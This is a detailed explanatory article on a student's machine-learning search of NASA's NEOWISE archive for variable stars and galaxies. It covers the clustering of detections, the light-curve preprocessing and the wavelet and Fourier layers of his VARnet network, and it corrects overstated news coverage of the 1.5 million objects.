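# The student who used machine learning to find 1.5 million variable objects in NASA's NEOWISE archive

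## The report, the student and the telescope

Matteo Paz is an American student. While at Pasadena High School in California, he wrote machine-learning software to search the archive of NEOWISE, a retired NASA space telescope, for stars and galaxies whose brightness changes. In May 2026, *VarWISE* (Paz, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) presented the resulting catalogue of 1.9 million candidates, which includes a stricter selection of about 457,000.

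News of the work spread before the catalogue did. In March 2026, Jalopnik's *Teen Discovers 1.5 Million Unidentified Space Objects Based On NASA Data* reported that Paz had devised a system that searched NASA data and found 1.5 million previously unidentified objects. On 13 March, Reid (2026) reported in *Pasadena high school student discovered 1,500,000 unknown objects in space* that the software had catalogued about 1.9 million objects, of which more than 1.5 million were new. The headline of an earlier BGR article, *This High Schooler Found 1.5 Million Unknown Space Objects That NASA Missed*, also claimed that NASA had overlooked them.

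The story was by then about a year old. Paz did the work at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and many of the quotations in the later articles come from Caltech's *Exploring Space with AI* (2025), published on 11 April. In its opening lines, the article credits Paz with 1.5 million "previously unknown objects in space", but further down it calls them "potential new objects". The first description appeared in the headlines, but the second is closer to what the project produced, since software had flagged these sources as likely to vary and people had examined very few of them individually.

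### How the project unfolded

Several reporters merged events from two summers into one. In the summer of 2022, Paz attended Caltech's Planet Finder Academy, where the astronomer Andrew Howard led a course in astronomy and related computing. Paz worked with Davy Kirkpatrick the following summer, through a six-week programme that pairs local high-school students with mentors in campus laboratories, although most of the articles name Kirkpatrick as his mentor at the academy. Kirkpatrick is a senior scientist at IPAC, the Caltech centre that processes and archives the NEOWISE data.

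Kirkpatrick planned for them to spend those six weeks finding some variable stars by hand in a small piece of sky, to show other astronomers what the rest of the archive might contain. Paz, who had come to machine learning through a school elective in coding and theoretical computer science, wanted to automate the search and run it on the whole archive. He also told Kirkpatrick on the first day that he was thinking of writing a paper. According to NDTV's *US Student Discovers 1.5 Million New Space Objects. Scientists Are Bewildered*, he built the program in six weeks. Caltech describes a longer process, in which Paz spent the six weeks drafting a model that began to show promise, got advice from four other Caltech astronomers on machine learning and variable objects, and kept working with Kirkpatrick through 2024.

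The first publication came out of that second year. *A Sub-Millisecond Fourier and Wavelet Based Model to Extract Variable Candidates* (Paz, 2024) describes VARnet, a neural network that uses a series of brightness measurements to detect whether a source varies. Paz submitted the paper in April 2024, and *The Astronomical Journal* accepted it on 23 September. He is its sole author and uses the name Matthew Paz on both this paper and the 2026 catalogue paper, so a search for "Matteo" may miss them.

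The 1.5 million objects are not in this 2024 paper, though many reports attribute them to it. BGR's report did so, and Smithsonian magazine's *High School Student Discovers 1.5 Million Potential New Astronomical Objects* says a study published in November described the breakthrough. Paz called the paper a "proof of concept" for a survey still to come. He timed the software on 25 square degrees of sky around the Orion nebula, containing 62,841,525 rows of data, or about one row in three thousand of the archive. He also ran it on several other regions and discussed a handful of the sources it flagged. The paper ends with a list of concerns to settle before any full run, starting with the computing load.

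The figure of 1.5 million comes from the project that Paz entered in the 2025 Regeneron Science Talent Search, a competition for American high-school seniors, where he won the $250,000 first prize. *Matteo Paz* (2025), a profile by Society for Science, which runs the competition, already uses the name VarWISE and gives totals of 1.9 million variables and 1.5 million new ones. Paz and Kirkpatrick meant to publish the complete catalogue during 2025, but the paper did not appear until May 2026, with four co-authors besides Paz. A reader looking for the objects in March 2026 would have found a journal article about the method and a competition poster about the result.

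According to the same Society for Science profile, Paz carried out the project "as a staff researcher under NASA funding", a detail that most of the news articles leave out. Caltech also reported in April 2025 that he was an employee, working for Kirkpatrick at IPAC in his first paid job. The Near-Earth Object Surveyor, another NASA mission, covered the journal's page charges for the 2024 paper. The work is still his own, but a headline that sets a schoolboy against NASA doesn't fit these facts well, because he did the work with NASA money at the institute that looks after the telescope's archive.

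### Variable objects and light curves

A variable object is a star, galaxy or other source whose measured brightness changes over time by more than the measurement error. Measurements of even a perfectly steady star vary a little, and those of a faint one vary a lot, so astronomers look for variation that the error cannot account for. They work from a light curve, the series of brightness measurements of one source, ordered by time. Its shape often shows what kind of object the source is.

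An RR Lyrae star, for instance, is an old star that swells and shrinks, typically in about half a day. Its brightness rises quickly and falls more slowly, so its light curve is a repeating sawtooth.

CV Boötis is an eclipsing binary, a pair of stars whose orbit is seen nearly edge-on from Earth. Twice in each orbit one star passes in front of the other and hides part of its light. In the NEOWISE data, most measurements of such a pair tend to show about the same brightness, with some fainter ones from exposures taken during an eclipse.

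V2860 Orionis is a nova, an outburst that happens only once within a ten-year survey. A white dwarf, the dense remnant of a dead star, draws gas from a companion star until the gas ignites. The system brightens abruptly and then fades. Many of these systems are too faint for the telescope to detect until they erupt, so the whole light curve may be a few points from one or two seasons.

An active galactic nucleus is the centre of a galaxy where gas falling towards a supermassive black hole heats up and shines very brightly. In a quasar, the gas outshines all the galaxy's stars together. The gas falls in unevenly, so the brightness rises and falls over months and years without a regular period.

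Astronomers want long lists of such objects because they can use eclipses to measure the masses and radii of stars directly, and pulsating stars called Cepheids to measure distances. The more luminous a Cepheid is, the more slowly it pulsates. Astronomers can therefore work out its true luminosity from its period, then compare that with its apparent brightness to find its distance. Paz and colleagues recall in their introduction that the relation between period and luminosity allowed astronomers to show that the Milky Way is one galaxy among many.

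### Magnitude, flux and dust

There are two ways of stating brightness, and the project uses both. Flux is the plain physical quantity, the energy that arrives per second on each unit of area, here counted per unit of frequency in a unit called the jansky. Magnitude is the astronomers' traditional scale. It is logarithmic and it runs backwards: a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in flux, and the brighter source has the smaller number. For W1, the telescope's band at 3.4 micrometres, Paz converts one into the other with

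flux = 309.25 × 10^(−W1/2.5) janskys,

where 309.25 janskys is the flux he takes for a source of magnitude zero. VarWISE covers sources from about magnitude 7.5, beyond which bright stars saturate the detector, down to about 16. Put into the formula, those limits are 0.31 and 0.00012 janskys, a range of some 2,500 to one. At the small end of the scale, a source that brightens by a tenth of a magnitude is sending about 10 per cent more light.

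All of this light is infrared, which matters most where there is dust. Most dust grains between the stars are well under a micrometre across. They block light effectively when its wavelength is about their own size or shorter, as with visible light at around half a micrometre. A wavelength of 3.4 micrometres is several times the width of most grains, so most of that light passes through. A cloud that dims visible light by ten magnitudes, a factor of 10,000, dims light at 3.4 micrometres by roughly half a magnitude, a factor of about 1.6. An infrared telescope can therefore easily detect a star that such a cloud hides from an ordinary telescope.

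Much of Paz and colleagues' case for the catalogue is that the big modern surveys of changing objects are poorly placed to see variables deep in the plane of the Milky Way or still wrapped in the dust from which they formed. Those surveys, from the ground and from space, work in visible light or just beyond it.

### WISE and NEOWISE

NASA launched the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer, or WISE, in December 2009 to map the whole sky in four infrared bands. The detectors for the two long-wavelength bands had to be kept extremely cold, so the spacecraft carried solid hydrogen as a coolant. The hydrogen ran out in late 2010. The two short-wavelength bands, W1 at 3.4 micrometres and W2 at 4.6, work without coolant, and the telescope kept observing in them for about four months before NASA put it into hibernation in early 2011.

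In December 2013 NASA reactivated the telescope under the name NEOWISE to search for asteroids and comets that come near the Earth. (Some of the news reports mistakenly give this as the reason for the 2009 launch.) It observed in W1 and W2 until 31 July 2024. Finding asteroids requires several exposures of the same patch of sky within a short time, to show which point has moved against the fixed stars. Each exposure also records the brightness of those stars, so ten and a half years of asteroid hunting produced a brightness record for the whole sky. The record is steady because there is no weather in orbit. Paz and colleagues note that the calibration of W1 drifted by much less than 0.01 magnitude, or under one per cent in flux, over the entire period.

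The spacecraft's orbit determined when it observed each star. The spacecraft circled the Earth above the line between day and night and pointed at a right angle to the Sun, so its view swept out a full circle on the sky in every orbit. As the Earth moved round the Sun, this circle turned by about a degree a day and covered the whole sky in six months. Neighbouring circles overlapped, so a given star appeared in a run of exposures, usually 12 to 16, over a day or more. It then stayed out of view for about six months.

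Each such run of exposures is called a visit. Most patches of sky received about 21 visits, or roughly 250 to 350 measurements. But a source near either ecliptic pole can have some 30,000 measurements, because all the circles cross at these two points, which lie at right angles to the plane of the Earth's orbit. Paz and his co-authors left out small areas around both poles, about 0.065 per cent of the sky, because such dense data pose a different computing problem.

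### Why a regular star does not look regular

When Paz simulated the telescope's timing, he placed the exposures of one visit 0.115 days apart, a little under three hours. A pulsating star with a period of 0.6 days would move through 0.115/0.6, or 19 per cent, of its cycle between exposures. If the first exposure falls at the start of a cycle, the next five fall 0.19, 0.38, 0.58, 0.77 and 0.96 of the way through it, and the seventh falls 0.15 of the way through the following cycle. Twelve exposures take about a day and a quarter and cover just over two cycles, with about five points in each.

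This would matter less if the telescope had kept observing the star, but it stopped for about 182 days, during which the star completed 303⅓ cycles. An astronomer with the data from both visits does not know that number, because twelve noisy points spread over two cycles will hardly fix the period to better than one per cent, and about seven periods within that range fit the data. A period of 0.598 days would give 304⅓ cycles in the gap and a period of 0.602 days would give 302⅓, and in every case the star would be a third of the way through a cycle when the telescope returned. Further visits help less than expected because they come at nearly the same spacing. A wrong period that fits the first gap fits the next one almost as well, and astronomers have to rely on the slight unevenness of the gaps to tell it from the right one.

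The pattern also does not show up when the measurements are plotted in order. On a chart 20 centimetres wide that spans the whole mission, one visit is less than a tenth of a millimetre across. The star appears as 21 thin vertical streaks, each running from near the star's faintest to near its brightest. A star that flickered at random over the same range would look the same. The sawtooth appears only in a phase-folded plot, which places each measurement at its position within an assumed period so that all the cycles overlap. To see it, one must already know the right period.

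Paz used MSX LMC 1689, a variable star close to the south ecliptic pole, to show how sparse sampling can obscure a star's signal. He compared its real, finely sampled light curve with a simulation of what NEOWISE would have recorded if the star were on the ecliptic, where visits are short and far apart. The signal is much harder to make out in the simulation.

This timing also limits which objects any method can find in the archive. At the spacing above, the telescope spent about 27 of roughly 3,900 days on a typical star, less than one per cent of the time. An event that lasts a week has about one chance in twenty of overlapping a visit. According to Caltech, Paz and Kirkpatrick learned early on that NEOWISE could not systematically detect and classify many of the objects that flash once and quickly, or those that change gradually over a long time.

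### The single-exposure table

IPAC's software found and measured the points of light in every image from the reactivated telescope. The results are in the single-exposure table, which has 199,762,421,143 rows. Each row is one detection, meaning one sighting of a point of light in one exposure. Paz needed each detection's position on the sky, time, W1 and W2 magnitudes and estimated error. Society for Science puts the data at nearly 200 terabytes, which works out to about a kilobyte per row.

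VarWISE uses 188,876,840,852 of these rows. The other nearly 11 billion date from the mission's incomplete eleventh year, and IPAC had not yet released them when the project began. The catalogue therefore covers ten years of observations, or about 20 of the 21 visits, and cannot include anything that happened only in the last months before the telescope shut down.

Astronomers have made smaller versions of the NEOWISE data by adding exposures together. This reduces noise and brings out fainter sources, and it loses little information about sources that change slowly. But it hides most of the variation in the star with the 0.6-day period. If the star's brightness follows a simple sine wave, the average of the twelve exposures in a visit retains about 12 per cent of the swing, so a star that varies by 0.3 magnitudes either side of its mean would seem to vary by less than 0.04. Paz and colleagues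 therefore used single exposures, even though these do not consistently detect sources fainter than about magnitude 16 in W1. More than half of the 748 million objects in AllWISE, the main catalogue that IPAC built from combined exposures, are fainter than that.

The table also contains bad rows, including cosmic rays that struck the detector, images smeared while the spacecraft was unsteady, and knots in glowing clouds of gas that the software mistook for stars. It has no column that assigns a detection to a star or galaxy. The dozen sightings of one star during one visit are a dozen separate rows, at positions that typically differ by a fraction of an arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Anyone who wants to draw a light curve must first find those rows and group them.

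## Grouping billions of detections into sources

A bright, isolated star is easy to pick out in the single-exposure table because all of its rows give nearly the same position. IRSA, the archive at IPAC that distributes the table, reports in *Astrometric Information* that 8.8 million NEOWISE measurements of about 76,000 bright stars scatter by 0.16 arcseconds in each direction around the positions from Gaia, a European star-mapping satellite. The scatter grows for stars fainter than about magnitude 12 in W1, and faint detections can be most of an arcsecond from the true position.

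Paz and colleagues decided against matching the detections to AllWISE or any similar list, because those lists come from combined exposures and do not always contain the same sources as single exposures. Grouping the detections by AllWISE source would have taken little work. IRSA's *Archive Preparation* explains that every row of the table already carries the number of the nearest AllWISE source, matched by position only, if there is one within 3 arcseconds.

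Two stars very close together, for instance, may have separate entries in AllWISE but appear as a single point of light in every NEOWISE exposure. The measured positions would scatter around a spot between the two entries, so matching each detection to the nearest entry would split the detections between the two stars. The AllWISE exposures also date from 2010 and early 2011, so a nova that erupted in 2016 has no entry unless the star was already visible. Its detections would match nothing or an unrelated neighbour. The team therefore grouped the detections using only the positions in the NEOWISE table.

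### Removing bad rows first

Before grouping the detections, Paz and colleagues kept only table rows with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 4 in W1 or W2. This ratio is the measured flux divided by its uncertainty, so a ratio of 4 means the brightness is uncertain by about 25 per cent. The filter removed many false detections, particularly in glowing clouds of gas.

Paz and colleagues also dropped every row with an artefact flag. The codes in IRSA's *Format and Column Descriptions* cover spikes and halos around bright stars, ghost reflections, and afterimages that bright stars leave on the detector. A capital letter marks a detection that may be only an artefact, while a small letter marks a real source whose measurement an artefact may have spoiled. Dropping both kinds removed some real measurements near bright stars. Many artefacts still got through. According to IRSA's *Cautionary Notes*,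 the flags catch glints, which are reflections from bright stars just outside the image, less effectively than in earlier WISE data.

### How DBSCAN finds the groups

The team grouped the detections with DBSCAN ("density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise"), an algorithm that Martin Ester and colleagues published in 1996. It finds areas where many points are close together. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of points but does not have to specify the number of groups, which is unknown for the sky. The algorithm can also leave stray points ungrouped.

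The algorithm takes each detection in turn and counts how many detections lie within a set radius, including the detection itself. If the count reaches a set minimum, that detection is a core point. Two core points within the radius of each other belong to the same group, so a group can spread from one core point to the next. A border point has too few neighbours to be a core point but lies within the radius of one. It joins that core point's group, but the group cannot spread through it. All other detections are noise.

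VarWISE uses a radius of 0.85 arcseconds and a minimum of 12 detections. A minimum of 4 makes for a shorter example. Suppose that seven detections lie along a line:

| Detection | Position (arcseconds) | Detections within 0.85 arcseconds | Count | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | A, B, C | 3 | border |
| B | 0.3 | A, B, C, D | 4 | core |
| C | 0.5 | A, B, C, D | 4 | core |
| D | 0.9 | B, C, D, E | 4 | core |
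| E | 1.6 | D, E, F | 3 | border |
| F | 2.3 | E, F | 2 | noise |
| G | 3.5 | G | 1 | noise |

B, C and D are core points and form one group, which A and E join as border points. A and E end up in the same source although they are 1.6 arcseconds apart, nearly twice the radius. F is only 0.7 arcseconds from E, but it does not join because E is a border point and cannot extend the group.

In the real data, most cosmic-ray hits end up as noise because they strike at random. Most asteroid detections do too, because asteroids move between exposures. But if the software repeatedly mistakes the same knot of gas for a star, those detections form a group just as a star's do.

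Both settings come from the 2024 paper. Paz estimated from the position errors that detections of the same source should lie within 0.85 arcseconds of each other. He set the minimum number of detections at 12 because the telescope usually recorded a source 12 to 16 times per visit, so most detections from even a single visit would count as core points.

Based on IRSA's figures, the 0.85-arcsecond radius seems generous for bright stars. If their scatter of 0.16 arcseconds follows a bell curve, only about one pair of detections in 900 will be farther apart than that. For a faint star with a scatter of half an arcsecond, about half of all pairs will be farther apart than the radius. But if that star has 250 detections, a detection at the centre of the cloud will still have about 190 others within the radius, far more than required.

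DBSCAN ignores the dates, so a faint star that shows up in only one exposure in twenty can still reach the 12-detection minimum over ten years. A nova that is visible during only one visit is easier to miss. Near the ecliptic, the telescope typically made 12 or 13 exposures per visit, so losing two of them to a filter or a cosmic ray would leave the nova below the minimum.

Paz also tried OPTICS and HDBSCAN, two related algorithms that look for groups of varying density. HDBSCAN has no fixed radius, and OPTICS uses one mainly to save time. This flexibility helps when real groups differ in density for unknown reasons, but the same telescope and software produced all the NEOWISE detections, so Paz could estimate in advance roughly how tightly those from a real source should cluster. In his tests, even after tuning, the two algorithms either picked out dense patches of nebula and noise or missed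 outlying detections that DBSCAN had recovered. The 2026 paper illustrates this with one small field in the Rho Ophiuchi cloud, a region full of false detections. Neither paper gives error rates for the three methods, so the choice of DBSCAN is based on Paz's argument about density and on inspection of the results.

### Cutting the sky into tiles

Clustering was bound to be the slowest step. In Paz's 2024 trial near the Orion nebula, it took 287 seconds, while the neural network's calculations took 0.41 seconds. At that rate, the whole table would have taken his computer ten days, and in practice longer, because clustering time grows faster than the number of rows. Comparing every row with every other was infeasible, since 189 billion rows make about 1.8 × 10²² pairs.

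Detections far apart on the sky cannot belong to the same source, so the team could split the sky and cluster each piece separately. They used HEALPix, a standard way of dividing a sphere into tiles of equal area. It starts with 12 tiles and splits each into four at every further level, or order, so order 5 has 12 × 4⁵ = 12,288 tiles, each covering 3.36 square degrees.

IRSA already supplies the table divided in this way. According to IRSA's *Strategies to Efficiently Work with NEOWISE Single-exposure Source Table in Parquet*, the full set of files takes up 42 terabytes, about a fifth of the size that Society for Science quotes. Each tile has between 1.4 and 108 gigabytes of data. When a tile was too big for the computers' memory, the team split it into as many as 64 pieces.

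The regions Paz and colleagues left out around the ecliptic poles are also tiles of this kind, and one has more rows than any other tile in the table. The paper lists nine excluded tiles, which would cover 0.073 per cent of the sky, but the 0.065 per cent given in its text would correspond to eight. They think a separate, narrower study would suit these regions better.

Dividing the sky into tiles could split the detections of a star near a border, turning the star into two sources or none. The team therefore added a margin of roughly 25 arcseconds around each tile, about 30 times the clustering radius. The runs on both sides of the border then include all of the star's detections and find the same group. Each run calculates the group's average position and records the group only if that position lies inside the tile itself, not in the margin, so the star appears in the list only once.

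The whole job took 91 hours on 308 processor cores, or 28,028 core-hours. A single core would have needed more than three years.

### What came out and what was lost

The grouping produced 456,124,525 sources, which account for 98.5 billion of the 188.9 billion rows, or 52 per cent, with an average of 216 detections per source. Paz and colleagues do not say how many of the other 90 billion rows the filters removed and how many DBSCAN labelled as noise. They published a table linking each object in the final catalogue to its original rows, so other astronomers can check the grouping.

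AllWISE contains 747,634,026 objects, about 291 million more than the number of DBSCAN groups. Faint sources explain much of the gap. IRSA's *Completeness and Reliability* reports that single exposures detect 90 per cent of sources at magnitude 15.8 in W1 in uncrowded sky. About 422 million AllWISE objects are fainter than about magnitude 16, which is more than the gap. The other 325 million are brighter, so even if DBSCAN recovered all of them, about 131 million of its groups must be something other than these brighter objects.

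Many of these are probably fainter stars that the telescope detected only occasionally, and others may be artefacts. The faint stars' light curves need care, because a star near the detection limit is more likely to enter the table when noise makes it look brighter than it is. *unTimely* (2022) describes a catalogue built instead by stacking the dozen or more exposures of each visit. Stacking twelve exposures cuts the noise by a factor of about 3.5, which should reveal sources about 1.3 magnitudes fainter.

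The other large loss of sources comes from crowding. The telescope spreads a point of light over about 6 arcseconds, according to NOIRLab's *unWISE*, so two stars a couple of arcseconds apart usually merge in the image. IPAC's software did not try to separate them in single exposures, so DBSCAN finds one source containing the light of both. If only one star varies, the steady light of the other makes the change look smaller. For example, if two stars are equally bright and one fades by half, their combined light drops by only a quarter.

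Near the Galactic Centre, the vast majority of sources are unresolved in single exposures. Paz and colleagues acknowledge that this artificially reduces the number of variables they find along the middle of the Milky Way. The loss matters because seeing through the dust there is one of the main reasons for an infrared survey.

DBSCAN can also miss stars that move quickly across the sky. A slow-moving star leaves a stretched cloud of detections that DBSCAN can follow from one visit to the next. A star that moves 2 arcseconds a year shifts by about an arcsecond between visits, which is more than the clustering radius, so its detections start to split into clumps of about a dozen that may not reach the minimum for a cluster. Paz accepted this loss because such stars are few and he was not looking for them.

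### Cuts to the light curves

Once the rows were grouped, Paz and colleagues removed more individual measurements before looking for variation. They dropped those from exposures with the lowest quality score, which are mostly streaked images, and those where the image was a poor match for a point of light, with a reduced chi-squared above 10 in W1. A good fit has a value close to 1. IRSA treats values above 2 as high but notes that real galaxies and blended stars can produce them too, so a limit of 10 is lenient.

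The last cut is riskier in a search for variable objects because it discards any point more than four standard deviations from the source's mean W1 brightness, which could include points from a real outburst. Paz and colleagues argue that outbursts that peak above this limit also appear at lower, but still raised, brightness in several visits, so the cut hardly affects their detection.

An example shows when that holds, assuming the standard deviation is calculated from the source's own light curve. Suppose a source has 20 visits with the same number of detections in each, and is brighter by an amount h throughout one of them. Without measurement noise, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95) × h, or 0.22h. The bright points lie 0.95h above the mean, or 4.4 standard deviations, so the cut removes them all. Noise increases the standard deviation enough that the cut keeps most outbursts smaller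 than about ten times the measurement error. If the outburst fills two visits, its points lie only three standard deviations above the mean, however bright it is, so the cut keeps them.

The reply therefore holds for events that last half a year or more. It is weaker for a bright event confined to one visit, such as the supernova in Paz's 2024 paper that appeared in one visit in 2023 and had faded by the next. It also does not cover dips in brightness. By the same calculation, if a binary's deep eclipse takes up less than about 6 per cent of its orbit, the cut could remove the points that show the star is variable.

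## How VARnet reads a light curve

After grouping the detections, Paz and colleagues had 456 million light curves, most of them from steady sources. They picked out the variable ones with VARnet, a small neural network built for this one task. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software feeds it examples with known answers and adjusts the weights until its output comes close to those answers.

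VARnet takes three numbers for each measurement of a source and returns a probability for each of a few classes, such as a steady source or a one-off event. It is not a language model or an agent that plans and runs searches. Ordinary software fetched the light curves, ran them through the network and stored the results. The network takes about 50 microseconds per source on one graphics card, and speed was the main reason for building it.

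### The cost of trying every period

The usual way to find a regular variable star is to phase-fold its light curve at one trial period after another and check each time whether the points settle into a smooth curve. The trial periods have to be close together, because over ten years a small error in the period adds up to a large error in phase. According to *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017), a guide to period searches, the number of trials needed is

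trials = n × T × f

where T is the length of the observations, f is the highest frequency of interest and n is the number of trials per peak, usually between 5 and 10. For ten years of data and periods down to a tenth of a day, that comes to between about 180,000 and 365,000 trials per source.

When Paz and colleagues later searched the sources that VARnet had helped to pick out, they tried 441,300 periods per source. Doing the same for all 456 million sources, which have 98.5 billion measurements in total, would have meant placing a measurement in a folded plot about 4.3 × 10¹⁶ times. If a processor core took 50 nanoseconds each time, including sorting and smoothing, the job would need about 600,000 core-hours. That is 82 days on the 308 cores that finished the grouping in 91 hours, or about two years on the 32-core computer that Paz used in 2024. Paz called such methods "prohibitively slow"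 for this archive. On this rough estimate, they were impractical for him, though not for a large computing centre.

Folding also works only for objects that repeat, so it would have missed novae and most active galactic nuclei. Its periods are less reliable when the measurements are few and unevenly spaced. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* simulated 1,000 periodic stars, each observed 60 times from the ground over 180 nights, and the best-fitting period was the true one for fewer than half of them. A wrong period matters less if the goal is only to detect whether a star varies, since it can still produce a neat fold. Paz decided to run a fast network first and fold only the sources it flagged.

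### Preparing the measurements

Paz rescales the magnitudes in each light curve before it enters the network, because a star of magnitude 8 and a star of magnitude 15 can vary in the same way.

Take an eclipsing binary that usually has a W1 magnitude of 12.0, which is a flux of 4.90 millijanskys (mJy). During an eclipse, 1,500 days after its first measurement, it drops to 12.5. Suppose that the middle half of its measurements spans 0.18 mJy and that the error of the eclipse measurement is 0.04 magnitudes, or 0.11 mJy. The eclipse measurement then goes through these steps:

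| Step | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convert magnitude to flux | F = 309.25 × 10^(−W1/2.5) | 3.09 mJy |
| Subtract the median | F − median | −1.81 mJy |
| Divide by the interquartile range | (F − median) / IQR | −10.0 |
| Compress | arcsinh of the previous result | −3.0 |
| Rescale the error | arcsinh(error / IQR) | 0.60 |
| Rescale the time | (days since first measurement) / 4,000 | 0.375 |

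The network receives the last three results: −3.0, 0.60 and 0.375.

The interquartile range (IQR) is the span of the middle half of the values. A few extreme values barely change it or the median, so if an eclipse affects 5 per cent of the measurements, the faint points remain far from zero. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would make the eclipse look smaller, because the mean would shift towards the eclipse and the standard deviation would grow.

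The function arcsinh(x) equals ln(x + √(x² + 1)). It leaves small numbers almost unchanged and grows like a logarithm for large ones. It would reduce a three-magnitude outburst in the same star from about 400 to 6.7. Most measurements of a typical star end up between −1 and 1, and Paz found that the network performed best with values near that range.

Dividing by the interquartile range gives every light curve roughly the same spread, whether noise or a real pulsation causes it, but the rescaled error preserves the difference. For a steady star whose scatter matches its listed errors, the rescaled error is about 0.74. A star of the same average brightness that pulsates by 0.3 magnitudes either side of its mean has an interquartile range of about 1.9 mJy, ten times that of the steady star, so its rescaled error is 0.07. The eclipsing binary spends most of its time at full brightness, so its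 rescaled error is close to that of a steady star, and only its outlying faint points distinguish it.

As written, Paz's formula for the error step mixes units. It divides the column w1sigmpro by the interquartile range of the flux, but IRSA's *NEOWISE Single-exposure Source Database* defines that column in magnitudes. Taken literally, the step divides 0.04 magnitudes by 0.00018 janskys and gives 6.1 instead of 0.60. This is probably a notation error, because Paz refers to the archive's flux error elsewhere in the paper. The table above uses the flux error.

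Times are divided by 4,000 days because the mission lasted slightly less than that, so they all fall between 0 and 1. Successive visits are then about 0.046 apart, and successive exposures within a visit are 0.00003 apart.

A graphics card processes a batch of light curves fastest when they are all the same length, so Paz pads the shorter ones with zeros. After the rescaling, a flux of zero corresponds to the source's median brightness, so the padding adds a flat stretch to the end of the light curve rather than a false dip.

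VARnet uses only W1 data. Paz chose W1 because it is the more sensitive band and has few anomalies. Paz and colleagues kept to W1 for the full run because they found that sources that vary in W2 almost always vary detectably in W1 too. The exceptions probably include some very red sources, such as young stars deep in dust, which can be bright in W2 but close to the detection limit in W1.

### Separating sharp changes from slow ones

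The prepared light curve, which has three channels (flux, error and time), first passes through three convolutional layers. Each slides a short set of weights along the series, multiplies the nearby values at each position by those weights and adds up the results. Using the same few weights everywhere makes the layer less likely to memorise the training examples. After a layer, VARnet sets negative results to zero. Without such a step, several layers in a row could do no more than a single larger one.

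VARnet then applies the discrete wavelet transform, which splits a series into two sets of values. The approximation is a smoothed copy of the series with half as many values, and the detail contains the sharp changes. The transform makes this split using a wavelet, a wave that is close to zero except during a brief stretch.

Paz uses a wavelet called biorthogonal 2.2. MathWorks' *biorwavf* lists its smoothing weights as −0.125, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25 and −0.125. The JPEG 2000 image format uses the same weights for lossless compression, as MathWorks' *Construct Perfect Reconstruction Biorthogonal Filter Bank* explains. Apart from a constant factor, each detail value is one measurement minus the average of its two neighbours. Two short series show the effect:

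| Series | Nine measurements | Approximation | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faint point | 0, 0, 0, −3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, −0.75, −0.75, 0, 0 | 0, −3, 0, 0 |
| Steady rise | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The faint point appears at full strength in the detail and only weakly in the approximation, while the steady rise does not appear in the detail. Together, the approximation and the detail contain enough information to recalculate the nine original values.

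Wavelets suit brief events because the detail also preserves where in the series each event happened. A Fourier transform describes a series as a sum of waves that run along its whole length, so it would spread a single faint point over every frequency. An outburst that lasts for one visit fills a dozen or more measurements in a row, so it shows up in the detail mainly as a jump at the start and another at the end.

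A single bad measurement produces the same kind of spike as an eclipse, and the transform cannot distinguish them. The later layers are more likely to, because they can combine the spike with its listed error and with any other spikes in the light curve. The real values are harder to interpret than those in the table because the transform works on the output of the first three layers rather than directly on the flux.

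Paz chose biorthogonal 2.2 after comparing how the network performed with each of ten wavelets. For each, he recorded the lowest cross-entropy loss over 500 rounds of training. For a single light curve, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even guess among four classes scores 1.39. The last column below shows each average loss as a typical probability for the correct class.

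| Wavelet | Lowest loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Biorthogonal 2.2 | 0.252 | 78% |
| Symlet 4 | 0.281 | 76% |
| Haar | 0.307 | 74% |
| Reverse biorthogonal 5.5 | 0.308 | 73% |
| Coiflet 3 | 0.316 | 73% |
| Daubechies 4 | 0.320 | 73% |
| Coiflet 1 | 0.351 | 70% |
| Daubechies 8 | 0.354 | 70% |
| Biorthogonal 1.3 | 0.394 | 67% |
| Discrete Meyer | 1.05 | 35% |

The discrete Meyer wavelet did only a little better than guessing, so Paz had good reason to avoid it. But the top two wavelets scored only about two percentage points apart, and Paz reports one result for each. Training runs of the same network can easily differ somewhat because they start from different random weights, so repeated runs might have changed which wavelet came first.

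### A Fourier transform of fixed size

VARnet uses three more convolutional layers to reduce the original signal, the approximation and the detail to four channels. The length of these channels still depends on the number of measurements, which can be a few dozen or several thousand, but the last part of the network needs input of a fixed size.

Paz tried recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time, but found them less effective. Attention, the mechanism at the core of language models, slowed the network and was hard to train. He settled on a modified Fourier transform, which he named the Finite-Embedding Fourier Transform (FEFT).

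The ordinary discrete Fourier transform compares a series of N values, x₀ to x_(N−1), with N waves:

X_k = (1/√N) × Σ x_n e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1

Here i is the square root of −1, and e^(−iθ) is shorthand for cos θ − i sin θ. The result X_k is large if the series contains a wave that completes k cycles over its length. (The sum printed in Paz's paper lacks the k in the exponent, but the matrix that follows it is correct.)

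The same calculation can take the form of a matrix with N rows and N columns that multiplies the series. The entry in row k and column n is ω^(kn), where ω = e^(−2πi/N). For a series of four measurements, ω is −i and the matrix, before the factor of 1/√N, is:

| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 1 | 1 | −i | −1 | i |
| k = 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
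| k = 3 | 1 | i | −1 | −i |

The series 1, −1, 1, −1 matches the row for k = 2 exactly. Multiplying it by the matrix and dividing by √4 gives 0, 0, 2, 0, so the whole signal is at two cycles per four measurements.

A matrix with N rows gives N outputs, which means that longer light curves produce more numbers. To get round this, Paz takes the logarithm of every entry, which turns ω^(kn) into k × n × z, with z = −2πi/N. The matrix of logarithms is therefore the product of two lists. The list v contains 0, z, 2z and so on, and it needs one entry per measurement. The list u contains the row numbers, which set the frequencies, and nothing in the calculation requires it to have N entries. Paz gave it 700:

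F_k = (1/√N) × Σ a_n e^(u_k v_n), for k from 0 to 699, with u_k = α_k (N − 1)

Here a_n are the values in one channel. The matrix now has 700 rows and N columns, so a light curve of any length gives 700 outputs per channel. The 700 numbers α_k are weights of the network. They start evenly spaced, at α_k = k/700, and training shifts them towards frequencies that help separate the classes.

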